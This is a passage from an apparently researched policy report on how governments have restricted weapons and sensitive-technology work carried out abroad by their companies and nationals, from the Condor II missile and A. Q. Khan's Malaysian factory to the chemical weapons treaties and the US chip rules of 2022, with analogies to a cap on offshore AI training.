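Intelligence services had leads on the Condor II by the mid-1980s, and more became public in 1988. That May, a bomb in the south of France destroyed a Consen manager's car. Many people blamed Israel, though no court established who did it. In June, US agents arrested Abdelkader Helmy, an Egyptian-born rocket engineer in California, for trying to ship missile materials to Egypt. He later pleaded guilty. Egypt's defence minister, whom investigators had linked to the smuggling, lost his post in 1989, and Egypt left the project around the same time.

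Export controls made parts slower and more expensive to get, but Argentina's finances probably hurt the project more. Carlos Menem, who became president in July 1989 during hyperinflation, wanted American help with the country's debts, and the US government wanted the missile program ended. Menem cancelled it over the air force's objections and in 1991 gave its facilities to a new civilian space agency. Argentina later gave up the remaining parts for destruction and joined the control regime in 1993.

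Iraq never got the Badr-2000 into production. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council banned Iraq from having missiles with a range above 150 kilometres. UN inspectors estimated the Badr-2000's range at 620 to 750 kilometres and supervised the destruction of the factories.

### The Khan network's factory in Malaysia

A. Q. Khan, the metallurgist who had led Pakistan's uranium enrichment work, ran a network that sold the technology to other states. It mainly sold gas centrifuges, which spin uranium gas at high speed to concentrate the isotope used in reactors and bombs. Libya was a customer, although it had ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1975 and so promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. Pakistan had never joined the treaty. Khan's European suppliers were subject to export-licensing laws, and European officials had learned to recognise centrifuge parts, so the network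 ordered them from ordinary engineering firms in countries where nobody was looking for them.

One of these firms was Scomi Precision Engineering (SCOPE), near Kuala Lumpur. B. S. A. Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman in Dubai who handled much of the network's logistics, arranged an order worth about $3.5 million, supposedly for the oil and gas industry. Urs Tinner, a Swiss engineer whose father was an old associate of Khan, oversaw the work on site. SCOPE sent the parts to Dubai in four consignments between December 2002 and August 2003.

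Malaysia had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it had no general law on exports of dual-use goods, which have both civil and military uses. Apart from leaving this gap, the government seems to have contributed nothing to the project. SCOPE denied any wrongdoing, and the Malaysian police concluded that the company had not known what the parts were for. The finding was politically convenient because the businessman who controlled SCOPE's parent group was the son of Abdullah Ahmad Badawi, who became prime minister in October 2003.

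American and British intelligence services had watched the network for several years. In October 2003 they learned that a German-owned freighter, the *BBC China*, was carrying SCOPE's crates from Dubai to Libya. At the German government's request, the owner diverted the ship to Taranto in Italy, where officials removed five containers. Boarding the ship at sea would normally have required the consent of its flag state, under the rule on enforcement that the *Lotus* judges set out, but Italy had territorial jurisdiction in its own port. The operation thus relied on the owner's nationality and the port's location, and needed no cooperation from Malaysia or Libya.

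Libya renounced its nuclear weapons programme that December. How much the seizure contributed is disputed, because Gaddafi had opened secret talks with Britain and the United States in March and was also under pressure from the invasion of Iraq and years of sanctions. The seizure did at least make the programme hard to deny. The search at Taranto missed another container of parts, which stayed aboard and reached Libya in March 2004.

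Malaysia was slower to change. It detained Tahir without trial in 2004 and released him in 2008. The US State Department sanctioned the chief executive of SCOPE's parent group in 2009. Malaysia did not pass a general export-control law, the Strategic Trade Act, until 2010, shortly before its prime minister attended a nuclear security summit in Washington.

### Resolution 1540 and the problem of non-party states

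A state could evidently join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, keep its promises, and still have no law to stop a private firm from exporting centrifuge parts. President George W. Bush had proposed a Security Council resolution on this problem in September 2003, and the exposure of Khan's network made the proposal more urgent. All fifteen Council members voted for Resolution 1540 on 28 April 2004 (UN Security Council, 2004).

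The text, published as the UN Security Council's *S/RES/1540 (2004)* (2004), places three main duties on every state:

- It must give no support to non-state actors that try to develop, acquire or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or their means of delivery.
- It must adopt and enforce effective laws that forbid non-state actors to do any of this.
- It must keep control of the relevant materials at home, through secure storage, border checks and controls on exports and transshipment.

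The Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group, points out that only the paragraphs setting out these duties use the binding phrase "all states shall", and describes the rest of the resolution as politically binding.

Chatham House, a London think tank, explains that the Security Council declared the spread of these weapons a threat to peace, which allowed it to set binding rules under Chapter VII of the UN Charter. UN members have already agreed, under Article 25 of the Charter, to carry out the Council's decisions. That agreement satisfies Article 34 of the Vienna Convention, which says a treaty cannot bind an outside state without its consent. Nearly every state belongs to the UN and is therefore bound by the rules, so a network like Khan's now has to look for a state that neglects to carry them out.

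Some governments objected to fifteen states making law for all the others. Reaching Critical Will's *UN Security Council Resolution 1540* says that the resolution "was not easily adopted", and that over a third of the UN's members took part in an open debate six days before the vote. Each of the five permanent members can also veto a resolution, so a Council cap on AI training would need both the United States and China to vote for it or abstain.

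The resolution also has gaps. It defines a non-state actor as someone who acts without a state's lawful authority, so the first two duties would not have stopped Libya's own officials. The duty to control exports would have applied to SCOPE's shipments. But the resolution doesn't explicitly require a state's laws to cover its nationals abroad, so each government decides whether its laws would cover people like the Condor engineers.

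By August 2025, 185 states had submitted a first report on their measures and eight had not, according to the 1540 Committee's *Briefing to the Security Council by the Chair of the Committee* (2025). Only 39 had submitted a voluntary action plan. These figures are weak evidence of compliance, since a state can report that it has hardly any relevant laws. The committee also keeps a table of each state's measures, but its *1540 Matrices* warns that the tables are "not a tool for measuring compliance".

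Figures from Malaysia's region suggest how large the gap may be. UNODA's *1540er Issue #4 (June 2026)* (2026), a newsletter from the UN disarmament office, reports that six of the eleven members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations have passed export-control legislation, 22 years after the resolution required all of them to do so. The committee has started updating its tables for a full review in 2027, but its expert group has vacancies. The UK government (2025) has also complained that objections from some committee members kept the experts away from outreach events.

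### The Garpiya drones and China

Resolution 1540 does not cover ordinary weapons such as the Garpiya, a Russian long-range attack drone that carries conventional explosives. It counts a drone as a means of delivery only if the drone is specially designed for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

Western sanctions over the war in Ukraine bar American and European firms from supplying the Garpiya's maker, IEMZ Kupol, which belongs to the Russian state arms company Almaz-Antey. Kupol went to China for parts and expertise that it could not easily get elsewhere. China has not joined the sanctions, and Russia can veto any Security Council measure that would bind China. Russian law doesn't restrict Kupol, whereas the German army went to Lipetsk to escape a ban on Germany itself.

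Reuters revealed the project in September 2024 in *Russia has secret war drones project in China, intel sources say*, citing two European intelligence sources and Kupol's documents. Kupol had told the Russian defence ministry that it had developed and flight-tested the Garpiya-3 in China with local specialists. The drone could carry 50 kilograms about 2,000 kilometres. In a later update, Kupol said it could produce the drone at scale in a Chinese factory.

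The deliveries Reuters could document were much smaller. Invoices from a Russian intermediary covered seven Chinese-made military drones, two of them Garpiya-3s, and one invoice was payable in yuan. Samuel Bendett, a specialist in Russian drones at the Center for a New American Security in Washington, said more information was needed to establish that China was hosting production.

A second Reuters investigation a year later, which the Greek site Reporter.gr carried, found closer ties but placed more of the work in Russia. Chinese experts had visited Kupol more than six times since the second quarter of 2024. They had assembled drones and trained staff in Izhevsk, Kupol's home city, and their flight bookings matched the dates of tests at a Russian military range. Documents listed the experts as employees of the Russian intermediary, but European officials doubted this. By then Kupol was making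 thousands of Garpiyas with Chinese engines and other parts, and Ukraine said Russia was firing about 500 a month. So the Chinese site may have mattered more for development and testing than for mass production.

The Chinese government denies any part in this. In 2024 the foreign ministry told Reuters that it was not aware of such a project and that China strictly controlled drone exports. This reply is hard to disprove, because Reuters could not identify the Chinese specialists. In 2025 the ministry said that China never supplies lethal weapons to either side in the war and strictly controls dual-use goods, which fits poorly with the evidence that Kupol received more than a dozen single-use drones from Sichuan AEE, a Chinese manufacturer.

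The US Treasury sanctioned two Chinese companies over the Garpiya drone in October 2024, including the engine maker Xiamen Limbach. Engines kept arriving through another Chinese firm, described in paperwork as refrigeration units. In July 2026 the European Union tried to target the whole production network. Its 21st sanctions package named 37 people and entities involved in making the drone, according to Digi24's *UE schimbă strategia și lovește cu sancțiuni două programe militare strategice*. Jacob Funk Kirkegaard of the think tank Bruegel told Euronews that the effort was worthwhile but would not decisively change the threat, because Russia has several types of long-range drone.

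The Insider's *ЕС ввел санкции против поставщиков компонентов для дронов «Гарпия»* lists eighteen companies that the EU sanctioned over their ties to the Garpiya drone, all with Russian legal forms. They make catapults, write flight software or truck finished drones to airfields near the front. The sanctions package also included some suppliers in China and India, but the sanctions aimed at the Garpiya mostly fell on firms that already worked for the Russian military and had little Western business to lose.

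On 18 November 2026, China tightened its own rules by restricting exports of drone components, including jet engines, autopilots and radio modules (Militarnyi, *China Restricts Exports of Drone Components*, 2026). Exporters can still apply for a licence (Vivdych, *Licensed, not banned*, 2026). Ukraine's sanctions commissioner said that the list covers engines for the Geran, Russia's other main family of attack drones. It is less clear whether the restrictions will affect the Garpiya, since the common version has a piston engine. The effect depends on which licences Chinese officials refuse, and by the end of November there was no public sign that the work with Kupol had stopped.

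### What moved the host governments

| Pressure | OTRAG | Condor II | Malaysian factory | Garpiya |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diplomacy | Zaire ended its lease; in Libya, pressure on the company worked better | Argentina cancelled the missile | Malaysia passed an export law in 2010 | China denied involvement |
| Supplier controls | Little used | Slowed the work and raised its cost | Missed the parts | Weak, because China is itself a main supplier |
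| Interdiction | None | US arrest of a smuggler in 1988 | Seizure at Taranto in 2003 | None known |
| Sanctions on firms or managers | None | Minor | Came after the work had ended | Output continued |

Diplomatic pressure worked on Zaire and Argentina because both needed money from the governments that objected, or from those governments' allies, and neither had yet earned much from its project. China is in a much stronger position because it is Russia's most important partner and the states that want it to stop depend heavily on its exports. The new licences may be a response to foreign pressure, but China could also want them for its own security.

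Supplier controls work best when only a few countries supply the item, as with missile technology in the 1980s. Small electronic parts are much harder to control. Shumlianskyi reports in *Russia's newest strike drones still depend on Western technology* that one Geran-4 shot down in August 2026 contained 76 American components, despite years of sanctions. Some were inside flight computers that a Chinese manufacturer had built to order for Russia. Advanced AI chips are probably easier to control than these parts, since few firms make them and a large training run needs thousands in one place.

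Sanctions on firms did the least to change a host country's behavior. They came too late in Malaysia, and in China they have missed at least one obvious target. Ukraine identified a jet engine from the Chinese firm Telefly in a Russian drone in September 2025. Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine listed a Chinese Telefly jet engine in a Russian drone*, found that fourteen months later the company was still not on the American, EU, British or even Ukrainian sanctions lists.

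Interdiction had the quickest effect, though on Libya, the customer, rather than Malaysia, the host. It depended on good intelligence, a cooperative shipowner and a physical cargo. With rented chips there may be no cargo to seize, but a government could ask the data center's operator, the nearest equivalent to the shipowner, to stop the computing job.

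## Prosecuting nationals for chemical and biological weapons work abroad

Resolution 1540 leaves each government to decide whether its laws cover its nationals abroad. The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), which took effect in 1997, requires each party to make it a crime for its citizens to work on chemical weapons anywhere in the world. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) of 1972 has no such clause. Nearly every state belongs to both treaties.

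### What the two treaties require

| | Chemical Weapons Convention | Biological Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|
| Where a party must ban the work | Its territory and other places under its jurisdiction or control (Article VII(1)(a) and (b)) | Its territory, and anywhere under its jurisdiction or control (Article IV) |
| Citizens abroad | Criminal law must cover them anywhere (Article VII(1)(c)) | Not mentioned |
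| Companies | Covered at home, but no duty to cover them abroad | Not mentioned |
| Type of law | Must include criminal law | "Any necessary measures" |
| Helping others | Banned, whoever receives the help (Article I(1)(d)) | Transfers banned to any recipient; other help banned to states and international organisations (Article III) |

Article IV of the BWC, which UNODA's *National Implementation of the Biological Weapons Convention* quotes in full, ends with the words "under its jurisdiction or under its control anywhere". These words do not seem to cover a state's citizens abroad. They more naturally describe places, such as a ship or an overseas base, although a lawyer could argue that they include citizens because nationality is an accepted ground of jurisdiction. The parties have also treated covering nationals as an addition to what the treaty requires. A text from the 2011 BWC Review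 Conference called on them to cover "natural or legal persons possessing their nationality", but only "if constitutionally possible", a condition that would make little sense if the treaty already required it.

Review conferences produce political commitments, which have become harder to renew. At the 2022 conference, the parties dropped the usual article-by-article review because they could not agree on its contents, according to Richard Guthrie's *The Final Document of the Review Conference and some reflections* (CBW Events, 2023).

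Bans on assisting others matter a great deal for work abroad, because a specialist in another country is usually helping with somebody else's weapon. Article I of the CWC forbids a party to help "anyone" do what the treaty bans, and Article VII requires it to make such help a crime for its citizens. A party must therefore be able to punish a citizen who designs a reactor vessel for another country's nerve-agent plant, even if he never touches the agent. VERTIC's *National Implementation Measures*, guidance from a London group that helps governments draft such laws, also lists assistance among the acts to criminalise.

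The BWC is less clear about assistance. Article III forbids transfers to "any recipient whatsoever", but its ban on other assistance names only states, groups of states and international organisations, so someone who advised a private group might not be covered. In CBW Events' *National implementation at WG6* (2025), Guthrie reads the article more broadly, as a duty not to help others "(not just states)". Article IV, which contains the duty to legislate, doesn't mention assistance or transfers, so a government has to read the two articles together to see what its law should cover.

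The CWC's nationality clause applies only to "natural persons", meaning human beings, so a party must bind companies on its territory but may ignore what they do elsewhere. This limit probably made the clause easier to accept, since some legal systems, including Germany's, don't hold companies criminally liable. Companies act through people, so the clause still covers a managing director who is a citizen, but it does not cover a foreign manager of the same company or put the company's money at risk. The 2011 BWC text does mention companies, although it is not binding.

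### British and American law

The UK's Chemical Weapons Act 1996 applied to acts abroad from the start, because Parliament passed it to implement the Chemical Weapons Convention. Parliament extended the Biological Weapons Act 1974 to acts abroad only in 2001, through the Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act, after the September 11 attacks. Both Acts carry a maximum sentence of life imprisonment.

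Both weapons Acts now apply abroad to British citizens, a few smaller categories such as British Overseas citizens, and companies incorporated in the UK. The coverage of companies goes further than the CWC requires. But neither Act covers what a foreigner with the right to live in Britain permanently does abroad, and neither treats a British company's subsidiary in Singapore as British.

Section 50 of the Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001 partly covers work done through a foreign subsidiary. It makes it an offence for a British person or company to help a foreigner do abroad what would be a crime for a Briton. Normally a person is an accomplice only if somebody else commits the main crime, and a Singaporean company that makes nerve agent in Singapore commits no crime under the Chemical Weapons Act. Under section 50, a British parent company that sent its Singaporean subsidiary the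 equipment could still be guilty. A cap on AI training would need a similar provision if firms could avoid it by handing their code to a foreign partner.

Section 175 of Title 18 of the US Code bans biological weapons, and section 229 bans chemical weapons. Both also ban assistance, and section 175 specifically covers assistance to "a foreign state or any organization". Each section applies abroad if the offender or the victim is a "national of the United States".

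Section 229 takes its definition of a US national from immigration law: a citizen, or a noncitizen who owes permanent allegiance to the country, which today mostly means people from American Samoa. US courts have generally held that a green card is not enough. A permanent resident could leave the United States, work on a chemical weapon in another country, and fall outside section 229 as long as no American was harmed and no US government property was attacked. The US rules on chip engineers, by contrast, also cover permanent residents.

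Section 229 applies to what corporations do in the United States, but it is doubtful that a corporation counts as a "national" whose conduct abroad is also covered. Prosecutors would probably rely on decisions that managers made at a U.S. headquarters, arguing that those decisions were conduct in the United States.

Courts have had few chances to settle such questions. The best-known prosecution under section 229 was of a Pennsylvania woman who spread chemicals on a rival's door handle and letterbox. The Supreme Court threw out her conviction in 2014, holding that Congress had not meant the law to cover local assaults.

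### How many states have these laws

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) administers the Chemical Weapons Convention and tracks each year which parties have reported laws to implement it. According to the OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025), 166 of the 193 parties had reported an implementing law by 31 July 2025, and 130 had reported one that covered everything on a minimum list. For criminal law covering acts abroad, 132 parties reported full coverage, nine reported partial coverage, and the other 52 had none on record.

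The number of parties with full coverage rose by only ten in twelve years, from 122 in 2013 to 132 in 2025, even though the OPCW reviews draft laws, sends reminders and runs workshops for officials. The real number could be lower or higher, because governments report on themselves and only 136 replied to the 2025 request. For the others, the OPCW generally carried over the previous entry. Of the 27 parties with no reported law at all, nine replied.

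No comparable annual count exists for the BWC, which has 190 parties according to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. However, *Recent Developments in the National Implementation of Biological Weapons Convention* (de Vries, 2023) reports a clear increase in criminal laws on biological weapons over eighteen years and notes that it coincided with Resolution 1540. The Security Council's order may have done more to bring about such laws than Article IV had in the three decades before it, though the timing alone can't prove this.

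A government may fail to pass or enforce a law for reasons other than hostility to the treaty. CBW Events describes some states that cannot find parliamentary time for a bill and others that have a law but not the money to enforce it. Parties to an AI treaty with a nationality clause would presumably have the same problems. If they legislated at the same pace as the CWC's parties, nearly a third would still lack full coverage 28 years after the treaty took effect.

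### Imhausen-Chemie and the plant at Rabta

West Germany decided to make its citizens liable for chemical weapons work abroad before the CWC required it to, largely because of Imhausen-Chemie, a chemical firm in Lahr. In the 1980s the firm helped Libya build a poison-gas plant at Rabta, south-west of Tripoli, which Libya said made medicines.

Imhausen bought equipment and commissioned drawings, nominally for a customer's "Pharma 150" factory in Hong Kong, and a network of trading companies sent the goods on to Libya. Ihsan Barbouti, an Iraqi-born businessman, coordinated much of the construction. A subsidiary of Salzgitter, a West German state-owned steel group, did part of the engineering.

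American officials raised the plant with Chancellor Helmut Kohl's government in late 1988, and the *New York Times* named Imhausen on 1 January 1989. The government first said it had no firm evidence. In February it gave parliament a report showing that German intelligence had passed on warnings about Libya's chemical weapons for years.

Police arrested Jürgen Hippenstiel-Imhausen, the managing director, that May. In June 1990 a court in Mannheim sentenced him to five years in prison for export offences and tax evasion. Neither charge depended on his nationality. The export offences concerned equipment and plans that had left Germany under false papers, and he had evaded German tax on the proceeds. A German engineer could have flown to Libya and worked on the plant, using only what was already there, without breaking the export law.

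A law of November 1990 closed most of this gap by amending the War Weapons Control Act. Section 20 of that Act now makes it a crime to develop, produce or trade in chemical or biological weapons, or to promote such work by others, with a minimum sentence of two years in ordinary cases. Section 21 extends this to Germans abroad regardless of local law, so an engineer can't defend himself by showing that Libya permitted the work, or even that Libya employed him to do it. Germany does not normally extradite its citizens outside the European Union, so without section 21 an engineer who came home might have faced no trial anywhere.

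It is hard to tell how many people the new law deterred. Rabta had already produced most or all of the roughly 25 tonnes of mustard gas that Libya declared when it joined the CWC in 2004. In the mid-1990s German prosecutors brought further cases over equipment for a second Libyan plant, at Tarhuna, so the reform didn't stop every supplier. But those cases again involved goods leaving Germany. The law may have had more effect on engineers who would have travelled without goods, and anyone it persuaded to stay at home would not appear in court records.

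### Frans van Anraat and Iraq

Frans van Anraat, a Dutch businessman, bought large quantities of thiodiglycol in the United States and Japan from 1984 to 1988 and sold it on through several companies, according to the International Crimes Database's *Public Prosecutor v. Frans Cornelis Adrianus van Anraat*. Thiodiglycol, an ingredient in inks and dyes, is one chemical step from mustard gas. Disarmament Insight (2009), an arms control blog, puts his deliveries to Iraq at 1,160 tons or more. Iraq used mustard gas against Iran and against its own Kurdish population.

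Dutch prosecutors did not charge him under the CWC or the Dutch law that carries it out. The treaty took effect nine years after his last deliveries, and a criminal court cannot apply a new offence to old conduct. They charged him instead with aiding and abetting genocide, and with aiding and abetting violations of the laws and customs of war. The war-crimes charge relied on section 8 of the Dutch War Crimes Act together with Article 48 of the Criminal Code, which deals with accomplices. The European Court of Human Rights' *Van Anraat v. the Netherlands* sets out these charges and what became of them:

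- On 23 December 2005 the District Court of The Hague acquitted him of the genocide charge, convicted him of complicity in war crimes, and sentenced him to 15 years.
- On 9 May 2007 the Court of Appeal reached the same verdicts and raised the sentence to 17 years.
- In 2009 the Supreme Court upheld the conviction but took off six months because the proceedings had lasted so long, as JURIST's *Netherlands high court upholds conviction of Saddam chemical weapons supplier* (2009) reports.

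The European Court of Human Rights then rejected Van Anraat's application. The judges found that using chemical weapons in war was already a crime under customary international law when he supplied the thiodiglycol, according to the International Crimes Database's *Frans Cornelis Adrianus van Anraat v. The Netherlands*.

The war-crimes charge required prosecutors to prove less about what Van Anraat knew than the genocide charge did. For genocide, the District Court required proof that he knew at the time that Iraq would use the chemical to destroy the Kurds, and it found none, according to the International Crimes Database. *Genocide v. war crimes in the Van Anraat appeal* notes that, for war crimes, the Court of Appeal was satisfied he knew Iraq could and would use the weapons against its enemies. The Supreme Court pointed out that he kept supplying thiodiglycol after the March 1988 attack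 on Halabja, which killed about 5,000 people, and that by then he was Iraq's only supplier, according to JURIST.

In a case over the proceeds of van Anraat's crime, the District Court of The Hague (2010) held that he had to back up any costs he wanted to deduct. The criminal courts eventually left his victims' claims aside as too complicated, so the victims had to sue separately. A civil court ruled for them in 2013, and an appeal court upheld the ruling two years later, according to Prakken d'Oliveira's *Decision that Van Anraat must pay compensation to victims of chemical attacks*, a statement on the law firm's website.

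The conviction depended on Iraq having used the gas. The supplier was charged as an accomplice to war crimes, so the charge would have failed if Iraq had only stored its shells. Under laws based on the CWC, a supplier who knowingly helps to make a chemical weapon can be guilty before anyone uses it. A criminal cap on AI training would likewise need to make the unlicensed training run itself the offence, because otherwise prosecutors would have to wait for the model to do serious harm.

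### Evidence, custody and a matching crime

A law covering nationals abroad lets prosecutors bring a charge, but the evidence they need is often in another country. Evidence was unusually plentiful in van Anraat's case because American customs officers had investigated the shipments in the 1980s, and UN inspectors had spent years in Iraq after the 1991 war examining its chemical weapons programme. Inspection evidence of this kind is rarely available, since few host countries have lost a war and admitted inspectors.

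Gotthard Lerch's case perhaps better illustrates the ordinary difficulties. German prosecutors accused Lerch, a German engineer living in Switzerland, of helping A. Q. Khan's network supply Libya's centrifuge project. His first trial, in Mannheim, collapsed in 2006 in a dispute over evidence the defence had not seen, some of it from intelligence agencies. A court in Stuttgart convicted him in 2008 after a negotiated confession.

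If a firm trains a model offshore, police might find its internal messages on computers in its home country, but they would need the host state's help to get the data center's usage logs.

Prosecutors also need to get hold of the defendant. Italian police arrested van Anraat in 1989 at the request of the United States, but he was released and went to Iraq, where he lived until the invasion of 2003. For about fourteen years, Dutch courts had jurisdiction over him because of his nationality, but the authorities could not reach him. He then returned to the Netherlands, where police arrested him in December 2004. Engineers with families and houses at home are more exposed to arrest than he was, since they will usually want to return.

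If the defendant stays abroad, his home state can request his extradition. Most extradition treaties require the conduct to be a crime in both countries, which is called double criminality. Some states also require this to try their own citizens for acts abroad, though Germany's section 21 does not. Most countries have a matching offence for chemical weapons, but 27 CWC parties have reported no law. Few countries, if any, make it a crime to train an AI model above a certain size, and the country that hosts an offshore run is especially unlikely to do so, since the firm probably chose it because it had no such law.

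### New passports and government programmes

A nationality clause covers people who are nationals when they do the work. It normally doesn't cover someone who gives up that nationality for another before starting, even if he trained in the first country. Few people would change citizenship to avoid one criminal statute, but a well-funded project could choose staff of other nationalities, including permanent residents of Britain and the United States, whom those countries' laws don't cover abroad.

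Legislators can widen the definition of a citizen. Kiribati's chemical weapons law counts "a person of Kiribati descent" as a citizen, presumably including people who have never held a Kiribati passport. This might work for a Pacific state of about 130,000 people, but in a country with a large diaspora it would cover millions of people with no other tie to the state, and other governments would probably object.

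The *Draft Convention on the Prevention and Punishment of the Crime of Developing* biological or chemical weapons would let any party's courts try offenders present in its territory. A change of nationality would not protect an offender who entered that territory, even just to change planes. The Harvard Sussex Program, an academic project, promoted the draft from the late 1990s, but governments have not adopted it. Even so, EU Non-Proliferation eLearning's *The role of national and international courts in compliance and enforcement* notes that some states have given their courts universal jurisdiction, which applies regardless of the offender's nationality or where the crime took place.

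Laws like these are of little use when a person's own government wants the work done. The Soviet Union was one of the three states that kept the official copies of the BWC, and after signing it secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. Its scientists did not risk prosecution at home for that work. The German officers at Lipetsk were in a similar position, and engineers on an offshore training run probably would be too if their government had quietly approved it.

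A change of government can lead to such prosecutions if the law allows them. Wouter Basson, a South African military doctor, led Project Coast, the apartheid government's chemical and biological weapons programme. After the transition to democracy, prosecutors charged him with fraud, drug offences and conspiracies to murder. The trial judge dismissed six conspiracy charges because the killings were to take place outside South Africa, and in 2002 he acquitted Basson of the remaining charges. The Constitutional Court ruled in 2005 that South African courts could have tried the six charges, but prosecutors did not bring them again.

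Some laws cover weapons work done abroad for a government. Botswana's *Chemical Weapons (Prohibition)* Act has a section on acts abroad and another that rules out official capacity and superior orders as defences. A scientist who does such work for his own government could therefore still be tried under a later government, which may give him some reason to hesitate.

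## Home governments and their own firms and staff abroad

Few governments openly want a chemical weapons plant on their soil, so host governments rarely protest when a state prosecutes its citizens for building one abroad. But ordinary businesses, such as a pipeline, a chip plant or an AI company, bring the host country jobs and revenue, so the host government may order the work to continue after the home government has ordered it to stop.

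### The Soviet gas pipeline, 1982

After Poland's communist government declared martial law in December 1981, President Ronald Reagan blamed the Soviet Union and restricted American sales of oil and gas equipment to it. The restrictions threatened a planned pipeline, about 4,500 kilometres long, from Siberia's gas fields to western Europe. European firms had signed contracts to equip it, and their governments wanted the work and the gas.

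On 18 June 1982 Reagan extended the embargo to equipment made outside the United States. The new rules applied to foreign companies that Americans owned or controlled, and to foreign companies with no American owners if they made equipment from American designs under licence. The rules made no exception for contracts already signed.

The European Community protested that the rules broke international law, citing the *Barcelona Traction* case on the nationality of companies. Britain and France went further and ordered firms to ignore the embargo. On 2 August the British trade secretary, Lord Cockfield, used the Protection of Trading Interests Act 1980 to forbid four companies to comply. One was John Brown Engineering, a Scottish firm that built turbines around General Electric parts. Dresser France had stopped work on compressors for the pipeline on instructions from its parent company in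 Texas. The French government requisitioned the company's services on 23 August, and three compressors left Le Havre within days.

The US Commerce Department responded with orders that cut Dresser France, and later John Brown, off from American goods and technical data. By contemporary accounts, Dresser's American offices also changed an access code, which locked the French engineers out of the design database they used every day. The French government could make the subsidiary deliver finished compressors, but it couldn't restore the subsidiary's access to a computer in the United States.

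Parts were a similar problem, because General Electric made the turbines' rotors and had shipped only about two dozen of the roughly 120 that the pipeline needed. A French licensee, Alsthom, could make more, but not quickly. When Reagan lifted the controls on 13 November, the Europeans had won the political argument but had only partly solved the supply problem, and no one could yet tell how long the shortage would have delayed the project.

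### The Dutch ruling in Sensor

A Dutch court considered the legal question that September. According to Quimbee's case brief, *Compagnie Europeenne des Petroles S.A. v. Sensor Nederland B.V*, a French company had agreed to buy 2,400 strings of geophones from Sensor, a company incorporated and based in the Netherlands. Geophones detect vibrations in the ground and help prospectors find oil and gas. The delivery terms listed the Soviet Union as the destination. Sensor, which the Texas company Geosource owned through a Dutch holding company, told the buyer that it had to obey the American embargo.

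The buyer asked the District Court at The Hague to order delivery, and Sensor argued that the embargo prevented it from delivering. The court found that Dutch law governed the sale. It accepted that a Dutch judge might sometimes give effect to another country's rules, but only if international law allowed that country to make them. It then considered three possible grounds for the American rule. *Compagnie Européenne des Pétroles SA v. Sensor Nederland BV* (2021), a law-report summary, lists them as nationality, protection and effects.

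The court held that Sensor was Dutch because it was organised under Dutch law and had its registered office and real centre of management in the Netherlands. A 1956 friendship treaty between the two countries also gave companies the nationality of the state under whose laws they were formed. The court added that the American rule seemed partly aimed at Americans who set up foreign companies to evade the embargo, but nobody had suggested that Sensor was such a company.

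The court accepted that the protective principle might cover interests other than a state's security and creditworthiness, but not the embargo's foreign-policy aim of putting pressure on Moscow over Poland.

The court also asked whether the sale would have direct and unlawful effects inside the United States, and couldn't see how a non-American company's export of non-American goods to the Soviet Union would have any. With no ground left for applying the embargo, the court disregarded it and on 17 September ordered Sensor to deliver.

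An English translation, *Judgment in Compagnie Europeenne Des Petroles S.A. v. Sensor Nederland B.V* (1983), made the ruling widely known. The ruling is a fairly weak precedent because it came from a lower court in urgent proceedings and bound no court elsewhere. Its reasoning on nationality still seems sound for an established business such as Sensor.

*Sensor* would help an AI company less if the company founded its subsidiary after its home state refused it a training licence. That would look much like the evasion the court mentioned and did not excuse. The home state could also argue that a dangerous model threatens its security, which is a stronger claim than disapproval of Soviet policy in Poland. The ruling also concerned only the subsidiary, so the United States remained free to punish the parent company in Texas.

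### Blocking laws

The British order of 1982 was an early use of a blocking law, which forbids companies from obeying certain foreign rules. A host state can go further and take over the company's management. In 1965 Fruehauf, an American trailer maker, told its French subsidiary to cancel an order for vehicles bound for China, because US law banned the sale. The subsidiary's French directors went to court, and a judge appointed an administrator to run the company for three months and complete the order. The US Treasury then dropped the matter, reasoning that the American parent no longer controlled the subsidiary.

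The European Union adopted its own blocking law in 1996, mainly against US sanctions on Cuba and Iran. It bars European companies from complying with the listed American laws, blocks the enforcement of related foreign judgments, and lets companies sue for their losses. A company that would suffer serious harm can ask the European Commission for permission to comply. China's commerce ministry issued broadly similar rules in January 2021.

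These laws are weakest against companies that need the American market. When the United States withdrew from the Iran nuclear agreement in 2018, the EU added the restored American sanctions to its list of foreign laws that European companies may not obey. The French oil company Total still left its Iranian gas project, even though the EU could fine companies for obeying the United States. Total had explained that US banks took part in more than 90 percent of its financing and that Americans held over 30 percent of its shares. The EU had no way to replace those banks.

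### American staff in Chinese chip plants

On 7 October 2022 BIS used nationality much more directly, by restricting what Americans themselves could do in China's chip industry. Its rules covered "US persons", meaning citizens, permanent residents, people granted refuge in the United States, companies organised under US law, and anyone physically in the country. Without a licence, they could no longer support the development or production of chips at a plant in China that made any of the following:

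- logic chips at the 16/14-nanometre generation or smaller, or with three-dimensional transistors
- working-memory chips (DRAM) with a half-pitch, a measure of how tightly their circuits are packed, of 18 nanometres or less
- flash-memory chips with 128 or more layers.

Support included delivering, transferring and servicing equipment, and helping others to do so. Such support counted even when the equipment had no American content and US export law did not otherwise apply to it. An American engineer working for a Dutch company could therefore need a licence to repair a Japanese machine in Wuhan.

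This part of the rules took effect on 12 October, five days after publication. That day ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-printing machines, told its American staff to stop serving customers in China while it worked out what the rules meant. KLA, a Californian equipment maker, stopped supplying and servicing advanced Chinese plants at midnight. American suppliers also withdrew engineers from Yangtze Memory in Wuhan, and Naura, a Chinese toolmaker, reportedly told its American employees to stop development work. Most of the visible withdrawal took about a week.

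The staff had strong reasons to obey. A wilful violation of US export law carries up to 20 years in prison, and many of them had homes or families in the United States. Their employers depended on American licences and parts. The rules were also vague, so companies withdrew staff before seeking clarification. BIS explained at the end of October that routine administrative work did not count as support. A year later, after Japan and the Netherlands had adopted their own controls, it exempted most Americans working for companies based in the United States or a close ally.

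China could do little to keep the engineers, because even if it had forbidden Chinese companies to dismiss them, they would still have risked prosecution in their home country.

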